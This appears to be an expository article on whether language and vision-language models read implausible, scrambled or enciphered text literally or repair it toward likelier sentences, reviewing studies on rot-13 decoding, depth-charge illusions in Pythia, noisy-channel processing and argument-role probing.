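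Context should matter more for pairs like "form" and "from", which differ only in the order of their inner letters. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found that only about one in 800 distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, belongs to such a group. They removed these words from 2.6 million otherwise intact sentences and had BERT choose between the candidates. BERT chose the right word 96.58% of the time without seeing any of its letters. In ordinary English, the more probable word is nearly always the correct one, so a model that simply preferred probable words would appear to restore the original text faithfully.

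### A scrambled candle sentence

Suppose a model has to restore an implausible sentence from the scrambled version "The mhoter gvae the cdnale the dguahter". Each scrambled word has only one solution, so the faithful restoration is "The mother gave the candle the daughter". A model biased toward probable text might instead write "The mother gave the candle to the daughter", even though shuffling letters within words can't remove a "to".

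A model could also restore the original words but still repair the meaning, so the researcher should ask for the restored sentence and then ask the usual question about the daughter.

| Restored sentence | "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter. | No | Faithful restoration and a literal reading |
| The mother gave the candle the daughter. | Yes | Faithful restoration, followed by repair of the meaning |
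| The mother gave the candle to the daughter. | Yes | Repair during restoration |

In a long sentence, adding "to" would barely change the recovery rate, because the word and its space count as only three edits. If scrambling had put the sentence a hypothetical 80 edits away from the original, a model that restored everything else but added "to" would still score 1 − 3/80, or about 96%. GPT-4's scores above 95% are therefore compatible with either repairing implausible sentences or restoring them exactly.

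The test also needs errors that can be corrected in only one way. In "The barber trimmed his braed", the last word could be "beard" or "bread". If the original word was "bread", a model that answers "beard" is wrong but has made the best available guess, as a person would.

### The right text or a likelier one

In the rot-13 cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Each message has exactly one decoding, so the probability of the decoded sentence shouldn't affect accuracy. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but 13% when it was improbable.

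The improbable answers were strings like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", which is hardly a sentence. The 13% shows that GPT-4 had trouble producing such strings, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 replaced them with something sensible.

Another of their experiments comes much closer to the candle sentence. The researchers replaced one word in each probable sentence with an unlikely but grammatical word at most two edits away. When decoding the altered sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the original, likelier sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 decoded a message about names that people "chanted" for security reasons as one about names that they "changed". It also decoded "owl" as "own" and "otters" as "others". In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", so the fifth letter of the encoded word ruled out GPT-4's answer.

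GPT-4 therefore often replaced the actual text with a more likely one. The task was difficult for GPT-4, which failed on about half of even the probable sentences. McCoy and colleagues argue that a model's expectations affect its answer when the decoding is uncertain, so a model that decoded every letter reliably should rarely make these substitutions. The result can't be compared with a human repair rate because no people took the test.

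### Ciphers and reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, did much better than GPT-4 but was still more accurate when the answer was probable text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues report that o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable answers and 47% of the least probable ones. It was almost as accurate on improbable text as GPT-4 had been on probable text, but its accuracy differed by 45 percentage points between probable and improbable answers, compared with 38 for GPT-4. It also generated more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, which suggests that those messages were harder to decode.

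Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy found that models were still sensitive to how probable the answer was even when they wrote out their steps. Their paper, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), tested words from five levels of probability with every possible shift of the alphabet.

*CipherBank* (2025) found similar behaviour in a broader set of ciphers. Models often replaced a word with a synonym, which decoding the letters could not produce. They seem to have decoded part of the message and guessed the rest from its meaning. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude 3.5's score fell from 59.17 to 25.08 and o1-mini's from 24.25 to 5.83. Noise makes guessing harder, but it also produces unfamiliar strings that are harder to decode, so the synonyms are better evidence of guessing than the fall in scores. All of these models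 are well behind those of late 2026.

### Copying damaged text from a page

The newest evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text and can transcribe a printed page. A correct transcription keeps any scrambled or misspelled words, so restoring the intended word counts as an error. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) gave 15 systems pages on which about 7% of the English words had scrambled inner letters. They prompted the general-purpose models to output all the text, without mentioning misspellings.

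| System | Errors on scrambled words that restored the original word |
|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% |
| Traditional text recognition (Tesseract, docTR) | 0% |

Lee and colleagues describe these figures as shares of all scrambled words, but their other results fit better if the figures are shares of the errors. If olmOCR had rewritten 58.6% of all scrambled words, its error rate for the whole page should have risen by about 4.3 percentage points, but it rose by 3.4. Either way, Gemini-3-Flash copied the scrambled pages almost as accurately as the clean ones, so a capable model can read text without correcting it.

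A stronger expectation of real words may make such corrections more common. *LinguDistill* (2026) compared two versions of a small vision-language model on 50 images of text that didn't form real words. The version with stronger language ability failed on 11 (for example, it read "PEAEC" as "peace"), and the other failed on four. With so few items, the size of the difference is uncertain.

Restoring "peace" from "PEAEC" keeps the same letters, but a model can also produce a word with different ones. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), the model DeepSeek-OCR correctly read "ayreadl" as "already", but read "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". That word fits many sentences but contains an "x" and a "c" that aren't in "eepetadr".

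*Reading or Guessing?* (2026) tested the effects of changing letters within words and changing the order of intact words, using pages in Greek and Arabic. Changing letters harmed the vision-language models more than it harmed traditional systems, though the paper notes that unfamiliar letter sequences could cause this even if the models weren't repairing words. Changing word order had little effect. The models mostly copied the disordered sentences as written, and their median error rates rose by at most 0.62 percentage points in Greek and 1.65 in Arabic. But a model can copy a sentence without settling on its meaning, so one that copied the candle sentence perfectly might still answer that the daughter received the candle.

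## Why models repair: error inference, shallow reading or word statistics

When a model reads "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and answers that the daughter received the candle, it may have inferred that "to" was missing. Or it may have combined "mother", "gave", "candle" and "daughter" into the most familiar event. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they look at how repair changes with the kind of error, model size and amount of training.

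The most detailed work of this kind concerns depth-charge sentences, such as "No detail is too small to be missed", and sentences with a misplaced "ever". In *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, Paape (2026) describes three explanations of why people accept these sentences and works out what each implies for a language model.

| Explanation | How a reader gets the usual meaning | What it implies for models |
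|---|---|---|
| Inference about errors | The reader applies the grammar, finds the result unlikely and takes the writer to have meant a similar sentence | More repair where the error is a likely one, if models can weigh errors at all |
| Shallow reading | The reader notices a negation and applies it to "missed" without working out the rest | Less repair in larger models, which can learn more of the grammar |
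| Stored construction | The reader has learned "No X is too Y to Z" as a unit with its own meaning | More repair in larger models and late in training, because the construction is rare |

Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023) defend the first explanation in *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*. They argue that a reader may infer that the writer meant "No detail is so small as to be ignored". Other linguists have proposed the stored construction because people keep misreading these sentences even after someone explains the problem.

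Human data have not settled which explanation is right, partly because the three share many predictions. All of them imply that the illusion is stronger when the repaired meaning is more plausible, and that people read an illusion sentence more easily than a similar bad sentence without a negation. Paape turned to models because researchers can vary their size and training.

### Mixed results from four early models

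In an earlier study, *When Transformer models are more compositional than humans* (2023), Paape tested Jurassic-1-Jumbo, RoBERTa and two versions of GPT-3 on 32 depth-charge sentences. He measured the log probability of the last verb. All four models gave "ignored" a higher probability after "No head injury is too trivial to be" than after the same words with "some". People show a much larger difference, completing the "no" version with "ignored" or a similar word about 80% of the time and the "some" version about 10% of the time.

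The models often preferred verbs that fit the literal meaning. RoBERTa gave "addressed" a probability of 14%, "treated" 9% and "considered" 7%, all above the 5% for "ignored". But the models also wrote nonsense after simpler control sentences. The smaller GPT-3, for example, wrote that some head injuries "are too trivial to be taken lightly". A model that makes such mistakes may produce a verb that fits the literal meaning without having worked out that meaning.

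A few completions give better evidence of interpretation. After finishing the head-injury sentence with "ignored", the larger GPT-3 added that a patient's history should include even minor recent injuries. Jurassic-1 added that all head injuries need to be taken seriously. Both additions fit the repaired meaning and contradict the literal one. But these are only examples, and Paape didn't count how often the models continued this way.

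### The Pythia experiments

Paape's 2026 study used Pythia, a family of base models trained on the same text, with copies of each model saved during training. Researchers can therefore compare model sizes or training stages without also changing the data. Paape tested the finished models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight training stages of the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

He wrote or collected 64 depth-charge items, each in eight versions that stop after "be":

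| Beginning of the sentence | Example of a literal continuation |
|---|---|
| No detail is too small to be… | noticed |
| This detail is too small to be… | noticed |
| This detail is not too small to be… | noticed |
| This detail is too small and should be… | ignored |
| This detail is too small and should not be… | noticed |
| Very small details can simply be… | ignored |
| Very small details should usually be… | ignored |
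| Very small details should usually not be… | noticeable |

The probability of a single word can be misleading. "Missed" may become less probable just because the model spreads its probability over more words, even if negative words as a group remain the favourites. Paape therefore generated the 50 likeliest three-token continuations of each beginning. He sorted them into positive ones, such as "noticed", and negative ones, such as "missed" or "left out", with help from two other people and the chatbot Claude. His score was

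score = log(total probability of negative continuations) − log(total probability of positive continuations)

If negative continuations had a total probability of 12% and positive ones 3% (invented figures), the score would be log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. Swapping the percentages would make it −1.4. A literal reader should score negative on "No detail is too small to be", and a reader under the illusion should score positive.

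For most of the control sentences, larger models more often continued with the kind of word the beginning called for, whether positive or negative. Smaller models treated "No detail is too small to be" like the beginnings that call for a positive word, while larger ones moved towards negative words, which people overwhelmingly choose. The illusion therefore grew with model size, but even the 12-billion-parameter model's score lay between those for the two groups of control sentences. Paape presents these trends in graphs, without numerical effect sizes, and notes that the 12-billion-parameter result might be the start of a reversal.

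Paape suggests that the small models may resist the illusion because they ignore "No" at the beginning and complete "too small to be" on its own, which happens to produce the literal verb. Their resistance therefore doesn't show that they read the sentence carefully.

One control complicates the explanation for the larger models. As the models grew, they also continued "This detail is not too small to be" with a negative word more often, although its literal meaning calls for a positive one. Paape suggests that the models may be reacting to a nearby "not", but larger models did better on "This detail is too small and should not be", where "not" is even closer to the end. The two beginnings that went wrong both contain a negation followed by "too small to be". A stored "No X is too Y to Z" pattern would explain only one of them, so the models may have learned a looser association between negation,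 "too" and negative verbs, which would be closer to shallow reading.

### The illusion that faded

For the misplaced "ever", Paape used 72 items in three versions, each ending in "have":

- "No shareholders that the executives misled have…"
- "The shareholders that no executives misled have…"
- "The shareholders that the executives misled have…"

Only the first beginning allows a continuation with "ever" or another word that depends on a negation, such as "any" or "yet". A model shows the illusion if it produces more of these words after the second beginning than after the third.

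The smallest model produced even more of them after the second beginning than after the first, which people never do. It was probably responding to the nearest "no". The next-smallest model correctly favoured the first beginning but still showed the illusion. The illusion weakened as models got larger and was absent from the largest. This fits the idea that smaller models read shallowly, and that models rely more on grammar as they get better at representing sentence structure.

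The stages of training fit less well. The 1.4-billion-parameter model continued the second beginning with "ever" or a similar word most often at about 1,000 training steps. At 10,000 steps it showed no illusion, but the illusion returned later in training. If learning the rule removes the illusion, further training should not have restored it.

Results from training give little support to the stored-construction explanation either. If it were right, a model would first complete "No detail is too small to be" literally and then learn the special meaning. The 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to separate the positive and negative controls at around 10,000 steps, but it kept treating the depth-charge beginning as positive. The evidence for a stored construction therefore comes from comparing models of different sizes. Following one of the larger models through its training would be a more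 direct test.

### From models to people

Paape uses the results to argue against inference about errors as the main cause of these illusions in people. The argument has two premises:

1. Base models can't reason about the errors that may have changed a sentence. Such reasoning would require something like a theory of mind, meaning an understanding of what other people think and intend.
2. Base models show the illusions anyway.

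He concludes, by Occam's razor, that we don't need to assume such reasoning in people. But he allows that it might still explain why people show the depth-charge illusion more strongly than the models do. The argument appeared in March 2026, and a brief search found no published reply.

The first premise is stronger than the noisy-channel account requires. The noisy-channel rule specifies how a reader should weigh possible sentences, but not the mental process the reader uses. Paape himself describes people's noisy-channel repairs as unconscious and nearly effortless. If people can make these repairs without deliberately thinking about the writer, a model might produce the same pattern without a theory of mind.

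A system that only predicts text could come to behave this way if its training text contained errors. The best possible prediction of what comes next would satisfy

P(next text | received sentence) = Σ P(next text | intended, received) × P(intended | received)

where Σ means adding up over all the sentences the writer may have intended. The last term is exactly what the noisy-channel rule calculates. Suppose, with the first section's invented odds, that five out of six writers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" had dropped a "to". Their stories would go on with the daughter holding the candle. A model that predicted such stories well would make that continuation much more likely than one in which the candle has the daughter. It would have learned to act as if it weighed the error, without any separate step of reasoning about writers.

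Real models may fall well short of this ideal. The candle sentence is too rare for a model to learn its usual continuation directly, so the model would have to generalise from other sentences with missing words. Similarly, for wrong words, Clark, Vigly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource-Rational Noisy-Channel Language Processing* that there is no general reason to expect a model trained on typical text to make a likely slip more probable than other unexpected words, unless the training data contain many such slips.

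A researcher could test this by training two copies of a small model, one on clean text and one on text with "to" missing after certain verbs. If the second copy also repaired missing-"to" sentences with verbs that had always kept their "to" in training, it would have learned something general about the error. If it repaired only sentences with the verbs that had appeared without "to", Paape's premise would look stronger.

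The second premise is only partly true of Pythia. The largest model showed one illusion weakly and the other not at all, and some smaller models hardly showed the depth-charge illusion. Paape's score is also a probability measure, and such measures don't show how a model understood a finished sentence.

A model could also pick up the illusion from its training text. People produce depth-charge sentences, and readers who infer the sensible meaning leave them uncorrected. The sentences then end up in the training text, where larger models can learn them more accurately. A model could therefore learn the word pattern without the process that led people to accept it, in which case the illusion in a model would be poor evidence about its cause in people.

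Some human results favour error inference, and any account without it also has to explain them. In Zhang and colleagues' November 2025 study of comparative illusions, scores based on the noisy-channel rule predicted which sentences people found more natural. According to Cong and Rayz, an earlier study by Paape found that inference dominated in formal tasks that required people to detect errors, though good-enough processing remained common.

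Paape's own proposal combines parts of all three explanations. He suggests that apparent mental corrections may be interference from similar constructions that a person or model has learned. "No detail is too small to be missed" would take some of its meaning from similar sentences such as "No detail is so small that it should be missed". This would not require a deliberate correction, but the proposal has no formula for how strongly each construction should interfere. If common and closely similar constructions interfere most, its predictions will be close to those of the noisy-channel rule, which favours likely sentences that a small error could have turned into the one being read.

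### Shallow reading and Bayes' rule in one formula

The accounts may also differ in degree more than in kind. Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, describe a reader who extracts only as much information from a word as necessary. The probability that the reader represents the word x as w, after the context c, is

p(w | c, x) ∝ p₀(w | c) × e^(−λ × d(w, x))

Here p₀ is the prior for w. The distortion d measures how poorly w represents x, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight distortion gets, and so how deeply the reader processes the word. At λ = 0 the reader relies only on expectations. As λ grows, the reader's interpretation gets closer to the word on the page.

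If the distortion d is the negative logarithm of the probability that a writer who meant w would produce x, then e^(−d) is that probability. At λ = 1 the formula becomes prior times error probability, which is Bayes' rule. Shallow reading and exact noisy-channel inference are then the same process at different settings.

The first section's invented figures illustrate this when we apply the formula to whole sentences. In that example, the plausible meaning is 500 times as likely as the literal one, and writers drop "to" once in 100 sentences and add it once in 1,000.

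| Depth of processing | Repair of "gave the candle the daughter" | Repair of "gave the daughter to the candle" |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| λ = 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| λ = 1 (Bayes' rule) | 83% | 33% |
| λ = 2 | 5% | 0.05% |

At every setting above zero, the reader repairs a missing "to" more often than an extra one. A difference between the two sentences therefore shows that the kind of error matters, but not that the reader weighs it exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

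Repair rates alone don't reveal the depth of processing either. At λ = 0.5, an error probability of 1 in 100 has the same effect as a probability of 1 in 10 at λ = 1. A shallow reader who accurately estimates how often writers drop "to" would give the same answers as a Bayesian reader who greatly overestimates it. To distinguish them, a researcher would need independent evidence of which errors the reader expects. For a language model, that might mean counting missing words in its training text, although the model may not have learned their frequency accurately.

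Li and Futrell used the formula to explain brain recordings. They divide a word's surprisal into a part for the shallow representation, which should match the N400 wave, and a part for moving from that representation to the actual word, which should match the later P600. Readers can first take "amusing antidote" for "amusing anecdote", which leaves much of the surprisal for the second part. The simulations use GPT-2 to estimate what readers expect, so they do not test how GPT-2 interprets sentences.

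The simulations also don't use true error probabilities. They measure distortion by the number of letter changes and the distance in meaning, which are both the same in either direction. Real errors can be more likely in one direction than the other, as with dropping and adding words. Similarity alone, whether in this model or in Paape's interfering constructions, would not explain the difference between "gave the candle the daughter" and "gave the daughter to the candle". That would take another factor, such as the frequency of each structure or knowledge of which errors writers make.

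### A language model with an error model added

Clark and colleagues built a system that weighs errors explicitly, which makes it a useful comparison for ordinary models. GPT-2 supplies the prior over intended sentences. A separate program turns an intended sentence into a possibly faulty one. At each word, it produces the word normally, skips it, inserts another or replaces it with one that has a similar form, a related meaning or a different grammatical form.

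The system infers the intended sentence from the words it receives. It keeps a set of guesses, called particles, each with its own version of the intended words and the errors so far. After every word, it keeps mainly the guesses that explain the text best, and it can also revise an earlier guess. For example, in "The fires were quickly pumped up by the mechanic", "fires" seems fine until "pumped" makes "tires" a much better explanation.

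In *A Model of Approximate and Incremental Noisy-Channel Language Processing*, the researchers first tested their system on the 2013 sentences. The system interpreted plausible sentences almost entirely literally. It mostly repaired implausible sentences that a missing word would explain, such as "The boy threw the apple the girl" and "The house shattered the earthquake". The researchers had given skipped and inserted words the same overall probability, so the preference for missing-word repairs came from the low probability of inserting any particular word.

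The system's error settings are partly unrealistic. It starts with an average chance of only about two in three that a word is produced normally, although it adjusts this estimate for each sentence. It also doesn't include exchanges as a type of error, so it could not repair the package sentence from the first section by swapping "from" and "to".

The second paper used 504 sentences from the brain-recording study of "anecdote" and "antidote". With more than eight particles, the system assigned lower surprisal than plain GPT-2 to recoverable errors such as "antidote" and "anecdotes". With 128 particles the difference was 1 to 2 bits, which makes the observed word two to four times as probable. Surprisal did not fall for unrelated words such as "hearse", because none of the errors the program models could easily have produced them. Li and Futrell's formula would class "antidote" as shallow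 reading, while this system treats it as an error it can explain.

The system was less successful at predicting which word people would correct. "The test of the devices were carried out" needs either "tests" or "was", and people changed the verb 60% of the time and the subject 29%. In the first paper, the system's preferences for individual sentences correlated with people's at 0.48, while two halves of the human data correlated at 0.83. In the second paper, letting the system reconsider earlier words improved the match up to a point, but the system still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Explicit error inference alone is evidently not enough to reproduce human corrections.

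### Looking for the same signs in plain models

The system suggests several signs of error inference that researchers can look for in models without an added error program. The evidence is patchy:

| Sign | Evidence from models without an explicit error program |
|---|---|
| More repair of missing words than of extra ones | Clear in the December 2022 ChatGPT, inconclusive in Vicuna |
| Likely slips become less surprising than ordinary prediction would make them | GPT-2 served only as the baseline |
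| A later word leads to the repair of an earlier one | Clark and colleagues regard this as outside the scope of purely left-to-right models, but do not test it |
| More repair after text full of errors | A limited search found no test |
| Less repair when less computation is available | Added sums had the opposite effect in three models, if their mistakes were repairs |

The last sign is especially informative because the two kinds of model make opposite predictions about it. In Clark and colleagues' system, fewer particles make it harder to find the intended word, so a reader with less capacity repairs less. In Li and Futrell's formula, a reader who processes less deeply relies more on expectations and repairs more. If the extra mistakes that Emura and Sugawara observed while models solved sums were repairs, they favour the shallow-reading account.

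The third sign needs a different test in a chatbot. A left-to-right model can't change its internal representation of "fires" after it reads "pumped", but its representation of later words can reflect the correction. A reasoning model could also write out "tires" before answering. Asking the model what the mechanic pumped up would therefore reveal a late repair that the probabilities of individual words might not show.

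### Who did what to whom, inside the model

If a model repairs a role reversal by inference, it should first work out the roles in the sentence as written and then infer that different ones were intended. A model that reads shallowly might never work out the written roles. The model's answers can't show which of these happened, but its internal workings might.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon encode who acts on whom, using versions trained only to predict words. They began with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared each sentence's hidden state with those for "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles but changes the grammar, and "The author saved the lawyer", which keeps the grammar but swaps the roles.

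In all four models, the similarity of two sentences reflected their grammatical form rather than whether the same person did the saving. Human similarity ratings did reflect who saved whom. The researchers also found little sign of these roles in smaller groups of hidden units. But some attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each token draws on other tokens, tracked the roles reliably across different grammatical forms.

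The models can therefore extract who did what to whom, but this information influences their overall representation of a sentence less than it influences people's judgements. Familiar word combinations could then override it when the two conflict. The study can't show whether this happens, because its sentences were chosen so that either person could plausibly perform the action. It also tested only models from 2018 to 2023.

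Kauf and colleagues reached a compatible view by studying implausible sentences. The models they tested gave closely related scores to active and passive versions of the same event, which suggests that the models' information about roles doesn't depend on one word order. Kauf and colleagues suggest that plausibility might still override the roles a model assigns, as it seems to in people and ChatGPT.

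To find out why a model repairs a sentence, researchers need to change the model's internal activity and see whether its interpretation changes. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) recommends such causal tests for sentences with reversed roles. Researchers could give a model "The laptop bought the teacher" and examine attention heads like those Denning and colleagues found. If the heads marked the laptop as the buyer but the model answered that the teacher bought the laptop, the model would have extracted the literal roles and then overridden them, as the inference account requires. If the heads already marked the teacher as the buyer, plausibility would have affected the roles from the start. Researchers could then alter the heads' output to test whether the answer depends on it.

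### The effect of instruction tuning

Paape excluded instruction-tuned models, as did Denning and colleagues, because human feedback adds information that ordinary text does not provide. Paape's first premise therefore doesn't apply to the version of ChatGPT that repaired missing words more often than extra ones. That chatbot was further trained on conversations and human preferences, which might have made it more likely to infer what users meant.

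Tuning could make a model more or less likely to repair implausible sentences. Because users make typing mistakes, trainers may prefer answers to the question a user evidently meant to ask, which would encourage repair. They may also reward close attention to the exact words, as in a logic puzzle, which would discourage it. The net effect could differ between companies and even between versions of the same model.

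Tuning could also change how a model answers without changing how it interprets the sentence. For example, whether Mistral's plausibility scores rose or fell after tuning depended on the testing method. A rise or fall in repair on yes/no questions could also come from a change in how the model answers.

The depth-charge illusion grew in Pythia, but for similar reasons that trend may not hold in the newest models. GPT-5's mostly literal answers to depth-charge questions don't establish that the trend has reversed, because GPT-5 differs from Pythia in size, data, tuning and reasoning. The tasks also differed, since GPT-5 answered questions about finished sentences while Pythia completed unfinished ones. A fairer test would give the same finished sentences to the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, in several sizes, and compare the probability each version assigns to "So we should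 treat even minor injuries" as the next sentence.
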